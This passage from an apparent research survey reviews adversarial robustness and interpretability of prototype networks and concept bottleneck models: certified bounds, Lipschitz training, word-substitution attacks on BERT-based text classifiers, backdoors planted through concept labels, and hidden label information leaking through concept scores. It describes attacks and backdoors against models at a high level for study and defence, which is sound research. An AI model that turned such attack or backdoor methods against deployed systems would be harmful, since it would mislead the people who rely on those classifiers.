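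*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) considers attackers with much less access. It tests the idea that prototype networks might be harder to fool because an attacker would have to manipulate the explanation too. The attacks targeted the predicted labels of ProtoPNets that classify marks on ballots, and didn't use the networks' parameters. Under one attack with a budget of 16/255, a ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 encoder kept 50.0% accuracy, and an ordinary VGG-16 kept 49.8%. With a ResNet-20 encoder, the ProtoPNet kept 50.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-20 kept 27.0%. After the attacked ballots were printed and scanned, all four networks classified every one correctly. The paper concludes that prototype networks are as vulnerable as ordinary ones when judged by accuracy alone, and it doesn't examine how the attacks affected their explanations.

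### The case for concept bottleneck models

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering CBMs for secure applications. A CBM has no projection step for an attacker to exploit, and its concepts come from labelled data. Baniecki and Biecek expect backdoors to be easier to discover in CBMs, because a person can compare a named concept with the image. CBMs also let the developer limit how many concepts each label uses, which could avoid the redundancy that makes prototypes easy to replace.

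This argument rests on the design of CBMs, since Baniecki and Biecek ran no experiments on them. The claim that nobody can swap the concepts is too strong for an attacker with full access. Such an attacker could exchange the names "red wing" and "brown wing" in a finished CBM without changing any number or predicted label. The tampered CBM would therefore keep all of its original accuracy, whereas the car-based ProtoViT lost some.

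The argument about names is stronger. Anyone who looks at a brown bird and reads "red wing" will notice the swap, but proving that a patch is the wrong prototype requires the training data. This advantage shrinks when only an expert can check the concept, as with a bone spur on an X-ray, and it depends on the concept scores measuring the concepts they are named after. Other researchers have planted backdoors in CBMs through the concept labels, although Baniecki and Biecek wrote that no work on such backdoors existed.

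## Prototype classifiers built to resist perturbation

Unlike ProtoPNet and its successors, older prototype classifiers have no deep encoder and compare images directly, so a small change to an image changes its distances to the prototypes only slightly. This makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label.

### A guarantee from two distances

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more prototypes per class and gives each image the label of the closest one. Suppose the nearest prototype of the right class, $w$, is at distance $a$ from the image $x$, and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance $b$, which is larger. An attacker changes the image to $x'$, at most a distance $r$ from $x$. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), every wrong prototype $v$ then satisfies

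$$d(x',w)\le a+r,\qquad d(x',v)\ge b-r$$

The label stays the same as long as $a+r<b-r$, which means

$$r<\frac{b-a}{2}$$

If an input is at distance $a=2$ from the right prototype and $b=5$ from the nearest wrong one, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change its label. A perturbation of size $r=1.4$, for example, leaves the right prototype at most 3.4 away and every wrong one at least 3.6 away. The guarantee applies if the attacker's budget is measured with the same distance that the classifier uses.

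*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves this bound for a large family of distances, including Euclidean distance and the largest change to any single pixel value, the measure used for budgets such as 8/255. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the shorter proof above, which needs only the triangle inequality.

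The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed $a$ and $b$. Saralajew and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 15 seconds, the time a competing method needed for one image. A deployed classifier could also reject every image whose bound is below the perturbation budget. No perturbation within that budget could then change the predicted class without the image being rejected. For handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, this rule also rejected about 20% of the ordinary test images.

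### Certified accuracy on small images

Saralajew and colleagues trained their prototypes with generalised learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which adjusts the prototypes to minimise the average of

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

over the training images. This pulls the nearest right prototype closer and pushes the nearest wrong one away, so training also tends to enlarge the guarantee.

On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, GLVQ classified 96.3% of the clean test images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, 79.4% of the images were both correctly classified and certified. PGD reduced accuracy to 83.6%, so accuracy under the worst possible attack within this limit is between 79.4% and 83.6%.

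Prototypes alone don't produce this result. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a probabilistic relative of GLVQ that adds up evidence from all the prototypes and trains with the usual classification loss. Its accuracy on clean digits was higher, at 98.3%, but PGD reduced it to zero. They attribute the difference in robustness to the training loss, which doesn't reward a large gap between $a$ and $b$.

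The bound can also greatly understate how robust a classifier is. It assumes that the attacker can move straight towards the wrong prototype and straight away from the right one in a single step, which is possible only if the image lies on the line between them. With Euclidean distance, Voráček and Hein instead calculate the distance to the boundary where two prototypes are equally close:

$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2\,\lVert w-v\rVert}$$

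For $a=2$ and $b=5$, the numerator is 21. If the image lies between the prototypes, they are 7 apart and the formula gives 1.5, the same as the simple bound. If both prototypes lie in the same direction from the image, they are only 3 apart and the boundary is 3.5 away. With many prototypes, Voráček and Hein solve an optimisation problem to find the exact smallest perturbation that changes the label.

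The table gives results on MNIST for a Euclidean budget of 1.58. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over all 784 pixels, each one changes by about 14 brightness steps.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, simple bound | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| The same GLVQ, exact calculation | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Voráček and Hein's classifier, exact calculation | 97.3% | 73.0% |
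| All training images as prototypes, exact calculation | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| GloRob, a certified neural network | 97.0% | 62.8% |

Improved bounds nearly doubled the certified accuracy of an unchanged classifier. Voráček and Hein also trained their own classifier to enlarge these bounds, and it beat all five neural networks with non-statistical certificates in their comparison. Randomised smoothing, a statistical method, certified more digits at a budget of 1.5, however. The prototypes are images that a person can look at, but there are 400 for each digit, so nobody is likely to review them all.

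The advantage disappears on photographs. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Voráček and Hein's classifier had 49.2% clean accuracy and 41.9% certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255, while a certified neural network reached 77.4% and 60.7%. This budget is tiny, since spreading it evenly over all 3,072 colour values changes each by less than one brightness step. At the more common budget of 8/255 per colour value, Saralajew and colleagues' GLVQ had 40.7% clean and 20.4% certified accuracy.

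Pixel distance is a poor measure of what a photograph shows. Two photographs of the same cat in different positions can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog in front of the same wall.

### Adding up evidence from several prototypes

ProtoPNet adds up many similarity scores for each class, so a bound based on the nearest prototype doesn't apply to it. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) derives a robustness guarantee for a classifier that sums scores in this way. RBF stands for radial basis function, a score that depends only on the distance to a stored point.

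In their classifier, called classification-by-components (CBC), a prototype can belong to several classes. It scores $e^{-d/\sigma}$, where $d$ is its distance from the image and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. The simplest version gives each class $c$ a weighted average $p_c$ of these scores. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so it multiplies or divides each score by at most $e^{r/\sigma}$. If all prototypes share the same $\sigma$, the right class $y$ therefore stays ahead of a rival $c$ as long as

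$$r<\frac{\sigma}{2}\ln\frac{p_y}{p_c}$$

If $\sigma=1$, the correct class scores 0.4 and a rival scores 0.1, no perturbation smaller than about 0.69 can change the label. With one prototype per class, the formula reduces to $(b-a)/2$.

The full CBC can also count the absence of a prototype as evidence. For example, the lack of a cardinal's broad beak supports the label "vermilion flycatcher". This makes the bound more complicated, but the idea is the same.

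Saralajew and colleagues tested small versions on MNIST, with 20 prototypes in total and a perturbation budget of 1. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to estimate an upper bound on robustness.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| CBC trained to enlarge its bound | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
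| CBC with a more flexible distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

The last classifier withstood the attacks best but had no certified accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the lack of certified accuracy to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which loses some precision at each step. Training CBC to enlarge its bound increased certified accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack, so the bound is not a reliable guide to which classifier is more robust in practice. Saralajew and colleagues also say it is unclear why all these small classifiers resist attacks so well, including those not trained for robustness.

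CBC reached 87.8% accuracy on CUB when placed behind PIP-Net's encoder, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net. With an encoder, the proof covers only changes to the vector the encoder passes to CBC, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the photograph.

### What an encoder does to the guarantee

A guarantee for internal vectors becomes a guarantee for images if the encoder can't stretch distances too much. An encoder $\phi$ has a Lipschitz limit $L$ if

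$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

for every possible change to the image. A perturbation of size $r$ then moves the internal vector by at most $Lr$. If $a$ and $b$ are now distances in the internal space, the label stays the same as long as $Lr<(b-a)/2$, or

$$r<\frac{b-a}{2L}$$

With $a=2$, $b=5$ and $L=10$, the guarantee shrinks from 1.5 to 0.15. The layers' limits also multiply, so ten layers that can each double a distance could together stretch it 1,024 times. Shrinking the encoder's output doesn't help, because dividing every internal vector by ten also divides both $L$ and the gap between $a$ and $b$ by ten.

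A Lipschitz limit would also restrict the Head on Stomach attack. In the earlier example, the attacker had to move the belly's patch vector by at least 0.62 to bring it close enough to the head prototype. A budget of 8/255 on every value of a 224 × 224 photograph allows a total Euclidean change of about 12.2, so $L$ would have to be below about 0.05 to rule out the attack for certain. An encoder that insensitive might struggle to separate two sparrows that differ in a few small markings.

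Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (2026), proved the general form of this result and used it to train small convolutional networks with a GLVQ classifier on top. For each training image $x$, they add random noise to get a neighbour $y$ and penalise the network by

$$\max\big(0,\;D(\phi(x),\phi(y))-L\,d(x,y)\big)$$

where $D$ and $d$ are the squared Euclidean distances inside the network and between the images, and $L$ is 1. The penalty is cheaper than adversarial training because it doesn't require a search for the most damaging neighbour. For the same reason, it doesn't establish the limit that the theorem needs. It discourages stretching in the random directions that training happens to sample, and an attacker will look for the direction that stretches most.

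Khalid and Paaßen compared four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. One used GLVQ, one used the penalty, one used both and one used neither. All four had similar clean accuracy, about 98% on MNIST and 70% on the other two datasets. The network with both kept the most accuracy under attack. On MNIST, it failed only when the digits had become hard for a person to recognise. On the photographs, changes that a person would ignore still altered its predicted label. Khalid and Paaßen call this level of robustness unsatisfactory for interpretability.

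Their attack takes a single gradient step, which makes it much weaker than PGD, and they don't report certified accuracy. The experiment supports combining the two ideas, but it can't show how much robustness would remain under a stronger attack.

Voráček and Hein's results show what can happen without a Lipschitz limit. To improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, they measured distances with LPIPS, the neural-network measure of visual similarity. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%. Certified accuracy was 40.5% against perturbations limited by LPIPS distance, while an earlier adversarially trained network kept only 9.8% under an actual attack. But the certificate applied only to LPIPS distance and gave no useful protection against ordinary pixel attacks. Accuracy was 49% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

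### Prototypes for classifying text

Prototypes can make a deep classifier harder to fool, even without a proof of robustness. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues tested this in *Robust Text Classification* (2023) with the language models BERT, BART and Electra. They replaced each model's usual final layer with a set of prototypes and a linear layer that takes the text's distance to each prototype as input. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to sort news into four topics and Wikipedia entries into nine categories.

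They used five attacks that replace or misspell words while trying to preserve the meaning. In the first test, they ran each attack directly against each model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT on the news articles.

| Attack | Main kind of change | Ordinary BERT | BERT with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words that fit the context | 17.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 78.0% | 42.6% |
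| PWWS | Replacement words | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| TextBugger | Deletions and other edits | 45.7% | 30.4% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 88.8% | 70.5% |

Prototypes lowered the attacks' success rate for every combination of model, dataset and attack, although TextFooler still succeeded more than half the time in most cases. Sourati and colleagues suggest that classifying by similarity to typical examples is less sensitive to noise than drawing a boundary between classes.

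For the second test, Sourati and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled three other models and gave the same texts to every classifier. The best prototype versions beat the ordinary models in 93.7% of the comparisons, but the researchers had chosen their settings for the highest robustness in these same tests. The values they tried for the number of prototypes, the distance and the training terms allow 270 combinations per language model, so some would probably look good by chance. Averaged over all settings, prototypes won in only 31.2% of the comparisons.

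The first test is more convincing because the prototype versions also had lower attack success rates in it, on average across settings. But adding prototypes to a language model doesn't guarantee a more robust classifier. Using only two prototypes made the models easier to fool, and so did a strong training term that packs texts tightly around their prototypes. Training ordinary models on altered texts worked better than prototypes in 71.2% of the comparisons on the collected texts, but it requires those extra examples.

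### What a certified label leaves open

None of these five papers certifies the explanation. The proofs cover the label, and Sourati and colleagues have no proof at all.

The triangle inequality could also certify which prototype is closest. Suppose the closest prototype is at distance 2, another prototype of the same class is at 2.2, and the nearest prototype of another class is at 5. The label is guaranteed to stay the same for perturbations smaller than 1.5, but the cited prototype is guaranteed to stay the same only for perturbations smaller than $(2.2-2)/2=0.1$. A classifier with 400 prototypes per digit probably has many such near ties. An attacker could then switch the cited prototype with a perturbation too small to change the label.

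With one prototype per class, the two guarantees coincide, because the label determines the prototype. One of Saralajew and colleagues' 2020 classifiers comes close to this. It represents each CIFAR-10 class by a single picture and 100 directions in which that picture may vary, and shows how near the input image is to the closest variation. As long as the label stays the same, that variation can't change more than the image does. The classifier certified 44.0% of the test photographs against perturbations of size up to 36/255, so its explanations for those photographs are also stable, although the paper doesn't make this claim.

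Networks that combine several prototypes need a separate guarantee for their explanations, which can change even when the predicted class doesn't. In one of Sourati and colleagues' examples, an attack changed a Wikipedia entry about a "professor emerita" into one about a "poet and scholar". The model still classified the entry as a person or organisation, but one of its two main prototypes changed from that category to creative works. This change makes sense for a poet, so a certificate that forbade every change of prototype would forbid some sensible ones.

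Stability doesn't make a prototype meaningful either. A Lipschitz limit keeps the encoder from placing similar images far apart, but doesn't stop it from placing very different images close together. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would be perfectly stable, but its prototypes would be useless as explanations. The text prototypes have a milder form of this problem. Sourati and colleagues found that most of them only reflected the label of the nearest training texts, so citing one adds little to the prediction.

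Saralajew and colleagues (2024) call it "misleading" to describe deep prototype networks as interpretable, because nobody can tell why the encoder places two images close together. They also found that the most similar prototype does not always determine the label. PIP-Net misclassified a fish crow as a common raven although its best match, a patch of feathers, was evidence for a crow. A weaker match with a raven's hooked beak had a larger weight and contributed more to the prediction. CBC limits the weights to prevent this, but Saralajew and colleagues claim only partial interpretability for the version with an encoder. They claim full interpretability only for the small version that compares whole images, which is also the only version with a robustness guarantee for input perturbations.

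## Concept scores that carry hidden information about the label

In a CBM, every number that reaches the label layer has a name, which seems to avoid the problem of internal vectors that nobody can read. But a name doesn't limit what a number can encode. Suppose two species both have a curved beak, and a jointly trained CBM scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. A reader sees a curved beak both times. The label layer can still tell the species apart if the second one's lead over the first is

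$$100\,(s-0.95)$$

where $s$ is the score. The lead is −4 at 0.91 and +4 at 0.99, so every bird gets the right label. Now a birdwatcher confirms that the beak is curved and sets the score to 1. The lead becomes +5 for both species, and the model labels every bird of the first species as the second. The correction was accurate, but it destroyed the distinction.

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry hidden information about the label. A single score $s$ can separate many species. If species $k$ typically scores $m_k$, a linear layer can give that species a total of $2m_ks-m_k^2$, which is highest for the species whose typical score is closest to $s$. The number of species one score can separate is limited only by how precisely the network can control that score.

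### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray task, which uses ten concepts to grade arthritis. They trained CBMs with one concept each and compared each CBM with a model given that concept's true value. If a score carried information only about the named concept, the CBM should do no better than this model. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the predicted grade.

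| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Each of the joint model's concept scores predicted the grade better than the concept's true value did. The tenth concept's score alone gave an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for its true value, and adding the other nine scores only reduced the error to 0.42. So that one score, which was supposed to describe a single feature of the knee, carried nearly all the information about the grade that the ten scores carried together.

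Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two training methods behave much like the true values, and that independent training may be the only safe choice. Their results for sequential training are less reassuring, because its error was lower than the true value's for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equal for the tenth.

### Why sequential training can leak

In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained without the labels, so training doesn't push it to encode label information in its scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the scores can contain this information anyway. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from both the training and test images. Both concepts were then false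 for every image, so a classifier using the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but the sequential CBM reached 69%.

The reason is that a score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". In the simplest case, a concept predictor computes

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and the label layer can recover $w\cdot x+b$ from $s$. This gives the image's exact position along the direction $w$, even if the answer to the concept is "no" for every image. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection of the data that preserves some of its structure. In the digit experiment, the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most. That direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

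A second experiment used artificial points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Labels could be predicted with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts and 99.3% accuracy from the features. A sequential CBM predicted the concepts with only 87.0% accuracy, yet it predicted the labels with 95.9% accuracy. When Mahinpei and colleagues restricted the concept outputs to between 0 and 1, label accuracy fell to 89.5%. Good label accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the concepts are relevant, because it also depends on technical choices such as the output function.

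### Thresholded scores

The obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label layer. In the opening example, both species would then score 1 and the hidden distinction would disappear. Mahinpei and colleagues tested how much information these *hard* concepts can carry by using meaningless ones. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images, and each concept recorded which side of one boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell even digits from odd ones, this time among 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s.

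| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard concepts | Accuracy, soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Thresholding removed much of the information, but 100 meaningless yes-or-no answers were still enough for 78% accuracy. Each answer narrows down where the image lies, and together they locate it fairly well.

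Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write that hard CBMs by definition cannot leak. They use a different baseline from Mahinpei and colleagues, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two papers. Parisini and colleagues count only information that a predicted concept carries beyond its true value. If a random concept correlates with even digits, its true value does too, so by their definition nothing has leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues count any information beyond what people would expect the concepts to carry. Both agree that the predicted label can be accurate for reasons a reader wouldn't guess from the list of concepts.

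Parisini and colleagues' definition of a hard CBM also requires independent training. If the label layer instead learns from thresholded predictions, it can use the concept predictor's mistakes to predict the label. Suppose the concept predictor wrongly answers "no" to "curved beak" for most birds of the first species. The label layer can learn to treat that "no" as a sign of the first species, and correcting the answer to "yes" would again produce the wrong label. But a reader can see from the photograph that "no" is wrong, which isn't possible with a score of 0.91.

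### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage helps a model most when the named concepts don't contain enough information to determine the label. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the biopsy concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the encoded information about spread too.

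Mahinpei and colleagues built a small example of this problem in which the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were "yes". They trained a joint CBM on only the first two concepts. These determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the label depends entirely on the third. A model that uses only the true values of the first two concepts can therefore average at most 75% accuracy. The CBM exceeded 90% because both of its scores also carried information about the third concept.

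They then gave the model a third, unnamed output, hoping it would capture the missing information. It didn't do so consistently, and in some runs it also picked up information about the two named concepts. In another experiment, they used concept whitening, which removes correlations between the internal representations of concepts. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

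Parisini and colleagues identify three other causes of leakage. The first is a small $\lambda$, the weight on concept errors in joint training. Increasing it reduced leakage but never to zero, and above about 10 the models either learned the label poorly or leaked more again. The second is a concept representation that can hold more information than the annotation, such as a decimal score for a yes-or-no property. The third is a label layer too simple for the task. For example, a linear layer can't compute "one of these two properties but not both" from true concept values, so joint training can reduce label error by encoding the answer in the scores.

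### Where concept predictors look

A concept score can also be misleading because it relies on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept predictor local if it uses only the region that determines the concept, such as the tail for tail colour.

Locality and leakage are separate properties. A predictor that infers a curved beak from the tail and outputs exactly 1 isn't local, but it doesn't leak. A predictor that uses only the beak is local, but if it outputs 0.91 or 0.99 depending on the species, its score leaks information about the species.

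The first evidence came from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird and those for leg colour missed the leg. This was true of independent as well as joint models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and found that models could judge a bird part without seeing it, and that the eye often influenced unrelated concepts. Such maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

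Raman and colleagues tested locality by changing the images. They started with artificial pictures that had a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The concepts named the shape at each position, and the shapes were independent, so the other positions held no information about a given shape. All the models predicted every shape correctly. They then used PGD to change only the pixels outside a shape's own region. The shape's concept score moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers, which is almost a complete switch from "yes" to "no".

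The main version of this test puts no limit on the size of the changes, so it doesn't show that invisible noise would have the same effect. Raman and colleagues report somewhat similar results with limited changes. Deeper networks did worse even when the number of parameters or the receptive field stayed the same. With adversarial training, the average movements were still 0.6 to 0.9.

For real photographs, they used a gentler test in which they blacked out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part. A local predictor's concept score should change only when the relevant part is hidden. The table shows the average change in the concept score on CUB and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls. It includes three newer designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, and a ProbCBM also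 models uncertainty about that vector. A label-free CBM uses language models to choose its concepts and needs no human concept annotations.

| Dataset and model | Right part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
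| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, which part was hidden made almost no difference. In one example, a model still predicted the colour of a blacked-out tail. Raman and colleagues suggest that CEMs and ProbCBMs may help because their scores change less, but a tail-colour score that hardly changes when the tail is hidden isn't local either.

CUB's species-level concept labels probably explain much of this, because they reward a model for inferring the tail from the head. Raman and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose $s$ other concepts each have a value that implies the concept in question with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each of those values occurs with probability at least $\beta$. A predictor can then ignore the concept's own region and still have an error of at most

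$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that none of these cues is present, if they occur independently. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.3$ and $s=10$, the error is at most about 8%. High concept accuracy therefore can't show that a model uses the right part of the image. More varied training data helped. When the training set contained half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the scores differed much less between photographs that shared a concept value.

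### Measuring leakage

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with $\lambda=0.1$ and the other with $\lambda=0.01$. Both predicted all concepts and labels correctly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model still predicted every label correctly, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

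They measure leakage with mutual information, $I$, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ the true value, $y$ the label and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the label in bits. If the two species in the opening example are the only ones and equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true value of "curved beak" is always "yes" and reveals nothing, but the score reveals the species. The CTL is therefore 1, its maximum.

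The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Let $N(a,b)$ be the information that two quantities share, $I(a,b)$, divided by the geometric mean of their uncertainties, $\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. The score for concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

ICL is positive if two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do. Parisini and colleagues average both scores over all concepts. On CUB, the correlation with the accuracy lost when all concepts are corrected was 0.72 for CTL and 0.67 for ICL. It was 0.44 for an earlier measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's score. That measure also indicated leakage in hard CBMs.

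Because CTL examines one concept at a time, it can miss information hidden in a combination of concepts. Two concept scores could each look random while their difference identifies the species. A low CTL score also doesn't prove that a bottleneck works, as a comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
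| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The ECBM's concept scores have almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image, not from them. The comparison uses one training run per model, so the small difference between CEM and ProbCBM may be due to chance.

Another approach is to check how well a few concepts predict the label. A long list of concepts can identify the species even without leakage, since eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, more than CUB's 200 species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the first $\ell$ true concepts and another on the first $\ell$ predicted ones. It averages the predicted concepts' advantage over all values of $\ell$, counting it as zero wherever the true concepts do better. Random or irrelevant concepts, like those of Mahinpei and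 colleagues, provide an even simpler check, since any accuracy above that of the true values must come from a source other than those values.

### Remedies and what they cost

Independent training with hard concepts prevents the label layer from learning a hidden code, but it can lower accuracy when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent CBM classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly, while a hybrid CBM, which passes 500 unnamed values to the label layer alongside the named concepts, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

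The unnamed values form a side channel that can openly carry other information to the label, so the concept list explains only part of the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also discusses a design by Havasi and colleagues (2022) that adds a side channel and predicts each concept partly from the earlier ones. Predicting concepts in sequence lets hard concepts reflect which properties tend to occur together, but the model can't compute them all at once. This design still responded well to interventions.

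Each concept's vector in a CEM can hold extra information, even though CEMs have no separate side channel. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs leak by design and favour accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also says that vectors tend to increase leakage. It approaches the problem through the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep everything about its concept and nothing else.

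Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees that leakage should always be removed. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage can be benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the component that an intervention changes. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for label errors made after all concepts have been set to their true values. In the opening example, the penalty would apply if the label layer couldn't separate the species with both beak scores set to 1, so the model would have to store the distinction elsewhere.

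The 73.3% hybrid model was trained this way, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the independent CBM, as evidence that it used concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. The average was 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different starting points and 2.0 for a hybrid without the penalty.

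This comparison doesn't settle whether the explanation is adequate, because the 500 unnamed values could each have a small weight and together outweigh the named concepts. Fifty weights of 0.1, for example, can contribute as much as five weights of 1. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage is no better at explaining what its concepts lack. That is a reasonable defence of a hybrid with a disclosed side channel, but it doesn't help a reader who believes the list of concepts is complete.

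In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the remedy. They prove that correcting a concept can do unlimited damage even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The label layer may have learned to combine the unnamed values with the concept predictor's typical mistakes, so fixing a mistake breaks the combination. The penalty also covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, but a busy user will correct only a few.

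Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, 91.2% of these sequences passed through a state worse than no correction at all. They then added a second penalty,

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the label error after correcting the set of concepts $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. It penalises every step that makes the prediction worse. The share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%, while label accuracy stayed at about 78% and concept errors were slightly higher than without either penalty. The harm was usually small to begin with. The average worst increase in the label error measure was 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both. Still, half of the sequences at some point left the user worse off than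 doing nothing.

### What leakage means for attacks

Leakage arises in ordinary training, without an attacker or tampered data. As a result, a readable list of concepts can misstate what determines the label. In the opening example, "curved beak" appears to support the label, but the real evidence is the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.99.

Leakage could plausibly help an attacker. To flip the label in that example, a perturbation only has to raise the beak score from 0.91 to just above 0.95, and the reader would still see a curved beak. If the label layer separated species by clear yes-or-no differences, the attacker would usually have to push some score across the middle of its range, which a reader could notice. Hidden codes also need large weights, which magnify the effect of any noise in the score. A difference of 0.08 needs a weight 12.5 times as large as a difference of 1 does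 to produce the same lead.

Published claims about leakage and attacks go further than the evidence, since a search found no direct test of whether leakier models are easier to attack. Raman and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues as an example of attacks that exploit leakage. Parisini and colleagues write that leakage can make backdoors easier to plant, citing a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues. Jointly trained CBMs leak more and their concepts are easier to attack, but joint training changes other things too, so this doesn't show that leakage is the cause.

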